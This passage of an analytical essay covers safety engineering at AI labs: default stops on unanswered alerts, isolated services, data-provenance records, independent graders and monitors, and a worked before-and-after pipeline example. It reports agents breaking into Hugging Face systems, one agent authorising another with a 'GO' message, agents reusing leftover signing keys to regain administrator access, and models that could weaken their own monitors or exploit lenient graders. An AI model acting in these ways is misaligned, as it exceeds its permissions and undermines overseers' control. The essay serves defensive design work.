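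Some past faults went unnoticed for longer than fourteen days. Anthropic took about a month to start correcting the first of its server faults in 2025, and about three months to discover Claude's first break-in during Irregular's tests. The longer wait that Amodei proposes would have covered the server fault and possibly the break-in, but someone would still have had to use or test the model in a way that revealed the problem.

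The rule exempts safety and security research, so staff may use a new model for that work during the wait once Anthropic judges it safe to use internally. Tech Trenches objects that the company itself decides which research counts. The exemption could also make a common-cause failure more likely, because the model people understand least may spend its first two weeks working on the safeguards that will monitor it, and could build its own blind spots into them.

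### Stopping when nobody answers

OpenAI's plan after the Hugging Face attack relies on two 30-minute limits. The first is for notifying staff, and the second is for staff to rule out a false alarm. If they can't rule it out in time, they are expected to pause the activity. The most severe alerts page someone at any hour, and that person can end the experiment.

In August, OpenAI was still building software to end an evaluation when nobody responds. 杨 reports that the company's September guidelines extend the idea to training, where a run should pause automatically if no one acknowledges a high-priority alert in time. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) lists fully autonomous shutdown for severe problems as the eventual goal.

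These rules create slack by making stopping the default. If the alert of 27 June, which was genuine, had counted as critical under the new rule, OpenAI's on-call staff would have had to show that it was false before letting the test continue.

Frequent stops slow training, but they can be worthwhile even when most alerts are false. If a stop costs *C* and prevents a loss of *L* when the alert is real, stopping is worthwhile whenever the chance of a real alert is greater than *C*/*L*. For example, if a stop costs $50,000 and a break-in costs $50 million, it is worth stopping for any alert with more than a one in 1,000 chance of being real. However, people who have stopped work for hundreds of false alarms may start to dismiss alerts without looking, or make the monitor less sensitive.

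An automatic stop can also do damage, for example by leaving a shared system half changed or by shutting down agents defending the company's network. Stopping a smaller part of the system is safer. In long-running sessions with its own models, OpenAI lets a monitor pause a single session, and the user, who usually wants the job finished, then decides whether the work should continue. A false alarm does little harm. When OpenAI replayed a small set of cases in which a model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions than before, and the company judged the ones they missed minor.

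Permission to continue has to come through a channel that agents can't write to. During the July attack, one agent questioned in its written reasoning whether it should run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, and it paused. Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated the message as authorisation and carried on.

### Fewer shared services

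A developer can remove a service that many agents share, or give each group of agents its own copy. It can also run tests on different machines and accounts from those used for training. These changes reduce two of Perrow's signs of complexity, parts that are close together and parts that share components.

OpenAI has taken some steps to add slack and reduce complexity. It removed Artifactory from the system that runs its research containers, and it now trains frontier models without live internet access. It also has two separate sets of network limits, one around the container and one around the whole cluster, and each is meant to hold if the other fails.

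Shared storage can connect agents that never run at the same time. On 19 July, agents running on a different research model found signing keys and code that earlier agents had left in Artifactory's storage, and used them to regain administrator access. Giving each run an empty storage area and deleting it afterwards would remove this kind of connection.

Separate systems cost more to build and maintain, and every copy needs every security fix. The copies can also become so different that a test no longer resembles the conditions in which people use the model. Separating the machines also cannot prevent one system from affecting another through the model itself, as when the research model's habits from training reappeared in the tests.

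Isolation can hide information from people as well as from agents. If each team sees only its own machines, nobody will notice that the same strange request has appeared in ten places. A developer can reduce this problem by restricting what agents can write while giving staff broad access to read. For example, each environment could send its logs one way to a central store that staff can search and agents can't reach. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI's guidelines recommend write-once storage for agents' transcripts, so that nobody can alter them later. Such storage would also preserve forged entries, so software outside the agent's container has to make the record.

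Anthropic is setting up highly restricted clusters for its most sensitive models. It is also replacing some outside software with its own versions, which Claude helps to write. This makes the company less exposed to suppliers' mistakes, but Claude then writes more of the software around it and becomes a shared component in place of several others.

### Fewer changes at a time, and records of data

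If a release contains 20 changes and one is faulty, an engineer can find it in about five tests by repeatedly removing half of the remaining candidates. If the fault appears only when two particular changes are both present, out of 190 possible pairs, simple halving can fail because separating the two makes the fault disappear.

Releasing one change at a time avoids most of this work. The interactions remain, but people no longer have to infer their cause from such indirect evidence. However, each change needs its own round of testing, and a queue will form if agents write changes faster than people can test them. Engineers can also blame the newest change too quickly. When Anthropic removed a workaround in 2025, it exposed an older bug, and restoring the workaround would have left that bug in place.

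Developers have only partly adopted the practice of limiting how many changes they make at once. Anthropic took an extreme form of this approach in April when it froze its training environments, so problems stopped multiplying while staff looked for them. In 2025, OpenAI tested the changes to GPT-4o separately but released them together.

Records of where data came from help when people discover a fault late. Each batch would be labeled with the checkpoint that generated it, the grader that scored it and the filters it passed. Suppose model A generated training data for models B and C, and C generated training data for D. If A turns out to be faulty, staff can use the records to see that they need to examine B, C and D, but not model E, which used none of that data. The records don't remove the feedback loop, but they let people trace it and undo some of its effects.

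Keeping such records takes storage and discipline, and it may conflict with promises to delete customers' data. A complete record can also be falsely reassuring, because it shows where data came from but not what traits the data carries. Under OpenAI's guidelines, developers should be able to identify every downstream use of a misaligned model, according to 杨. OpenAI also plans stronger filters for model-written data, which would help mainly with faults a filter can detect.

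### Independent graders and monitors

A developer can build its graders and reviewers on different models from the one they judge, so that they share fewer components and blind spots with it. However, the most independent model usually belongs to a competitor, and the developer may not want to send it confidential code. An older model from the same developer is easier to use but may have learned from much of the same data. Different graders will also disagree, and a model in training can learn to exploit whichever is more lenient.

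OpenAI has instead varied the method of checking. In the monitoring system it introduced in August, small detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every word fragment the model produces. They pass suspicious cases to larger automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and available reasoning. This saves computing power, but the investigators can't catch anything the detectors miss, however different their methods are.

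Keeping monitoring signals out of the training reward removes an interaction between two controls, but it also rules out an easy correction. Staff who find a plan to cheat in a model's written reasoning can't simply lower its score. They have to repair the task that rewarded the cheating, or penalise the action through a grader that has no access to the reasoning.

The monitor can still influence training, though more slowly, if staff discard each bad checkpoint it catches and train again. Suppose it catches 95 per cent of bad checkpoints. If the faults keep recurring and the misses are independent, the chance that a bad checkpoint gets past the monitor within 20 attempts is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent. A developer could reserve one monitor for the final decision and not use it to choose between checkpoints during training.

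Anthropic and OpenAI have both accidentally broken their own rules against training on models' reasoning. OpenAI's error affected several releases, from GPT-5.1 Instant to GPT-5.4 Thinking, according to *OpenAI Just Admitted a Safety Process Went Wrong During Training*, an online summary of the company's May 2026 disclosure. Written rules did not prevent these errors, and OpenAI has since expanded the program that searches for them.

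### Smaller, specialised models

A more drastic change would be to replace one general model with many small ones, each trained for a single job such as filtering documents or grading mathematics. A narrow model has fewer possible inputs and outputs, so people can test it more thoroughly. Its connections can also have a single purpose, as in Perrow's linear systems. Developers could also put a check between one model and the next, as in the older translation systems that Bianchi and colleagues described.

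The weakness of using many models is the number of interfaces between them. The failures in Wu's study of an AI assistant arose where its parts connected. Twenty models that can all exchange work have 190 possible connections, whereas twenty in a fixed sequence have 19. The sequence is simpler only if developers block the other 171 connections and nobody reopens them for convenience.

Errors also add up along a sequence. If a general model gets a task right 90 per cent of the time, a sequence of 20 specialised models with independent errors would match it only if each model were right about 99.5 per cent of the time. Checks between the models lower that requirement, but each check adds another part to the system. And if a developer fine-tunes all 20 from one base model, they may share its blind spots and pass traits to one another through their data.

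Developers already use small models for some jobs, including data filtering and the first stage of OpenAI's monitoring. For research and coding, they have moved towards general agents, which can complete whole tasks. Specialised models therefore make the most sense as graders and monitors, which have tasks narrow enough for people to test.

### Who may stop and who may restart

OpenAI is centralising its response to incidents by deciding which behaviours staff must escalate and who may pause a run, isolate a system or approve its return. This raises Perrow's dilemma over authority. One decision can now halt thousands of agents at once, but an engineer who could repair a broken grader in ten minutes may have to wait hours for approval from a manager who has never seen the code.

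Because halting most training does no damage, a developer could let any employee stop a run but require a small group to approve the restart. The more serious mistake at OpenAI in July was resuming the tests two days after staff found the break-in. A useful rule would require the approving group to consult every team that had seen unusual behaviour, including teams with no formal part in the response.

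Isolation also makes it easier to decide who may make repairs. A team with its own copy of a service can repair it without affecting anyone else, so relying on the team's judgement carries less risk. Only changes to what the teams still share then need central approval.

### One pipeline before and after

Suppose a laboratory has 2,000 agents that attempt coding tasks. An automated grader scores the attempts, and every six hours the successful ones go into the training data for the next model. The agents and the grader all get their software from one package service.

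At 6 p.m. on Friday, a routine update to that service makes the grader accept programs that crash. An hour later, an alert goes out because scores have jumped, but the engineer on call doesn't answer. A colleague notices the problem just after 6 a.m. on Sunday. By then, six bad batches have gone into training. Nobody recorded which version of the grader scored each batch, so staff discard everything from the past week.

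The laboratory then divides the package service, holds new data for 48 hours, pauses training when nobody answers an alert, and records the origin of each batch.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Package service | One copy serves all 2,000 agents and the grader | Each of 20 groups has its own copy and grader, and engineers update one group at a time |
| New training data | Goes to the next model every six hours | Each batch waits 48 hours |
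| Unanswered alert | Training continues | The affected group pauses after 30 minutes |
| Records | Each batch has only a date | Each batch lists its model, grader and software versions |
| Result of the same fault | Six bad batches reach the next model, and staff discard 28 | One group of 100 agents loses 90 minutes of work |
| Result if no alert goes off | The same | Staff find six bad batches from one group, all still waiting, and discard only those |

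With these changes, the laboratory has to keep 20 copies secure, use training data that is two days older, and sometimes pause for false alarms. The changes would also do little about a flaw in the grader's design, because all 20 groups share it. If no alert went off and staff took four days to notice the flaw, the first bad batches would leave the hold after two days and reach the next model. Staff could use the records to identify which batches to remove, but keeping them out in the first place would have required a longer hold or a second grader of a different kind.
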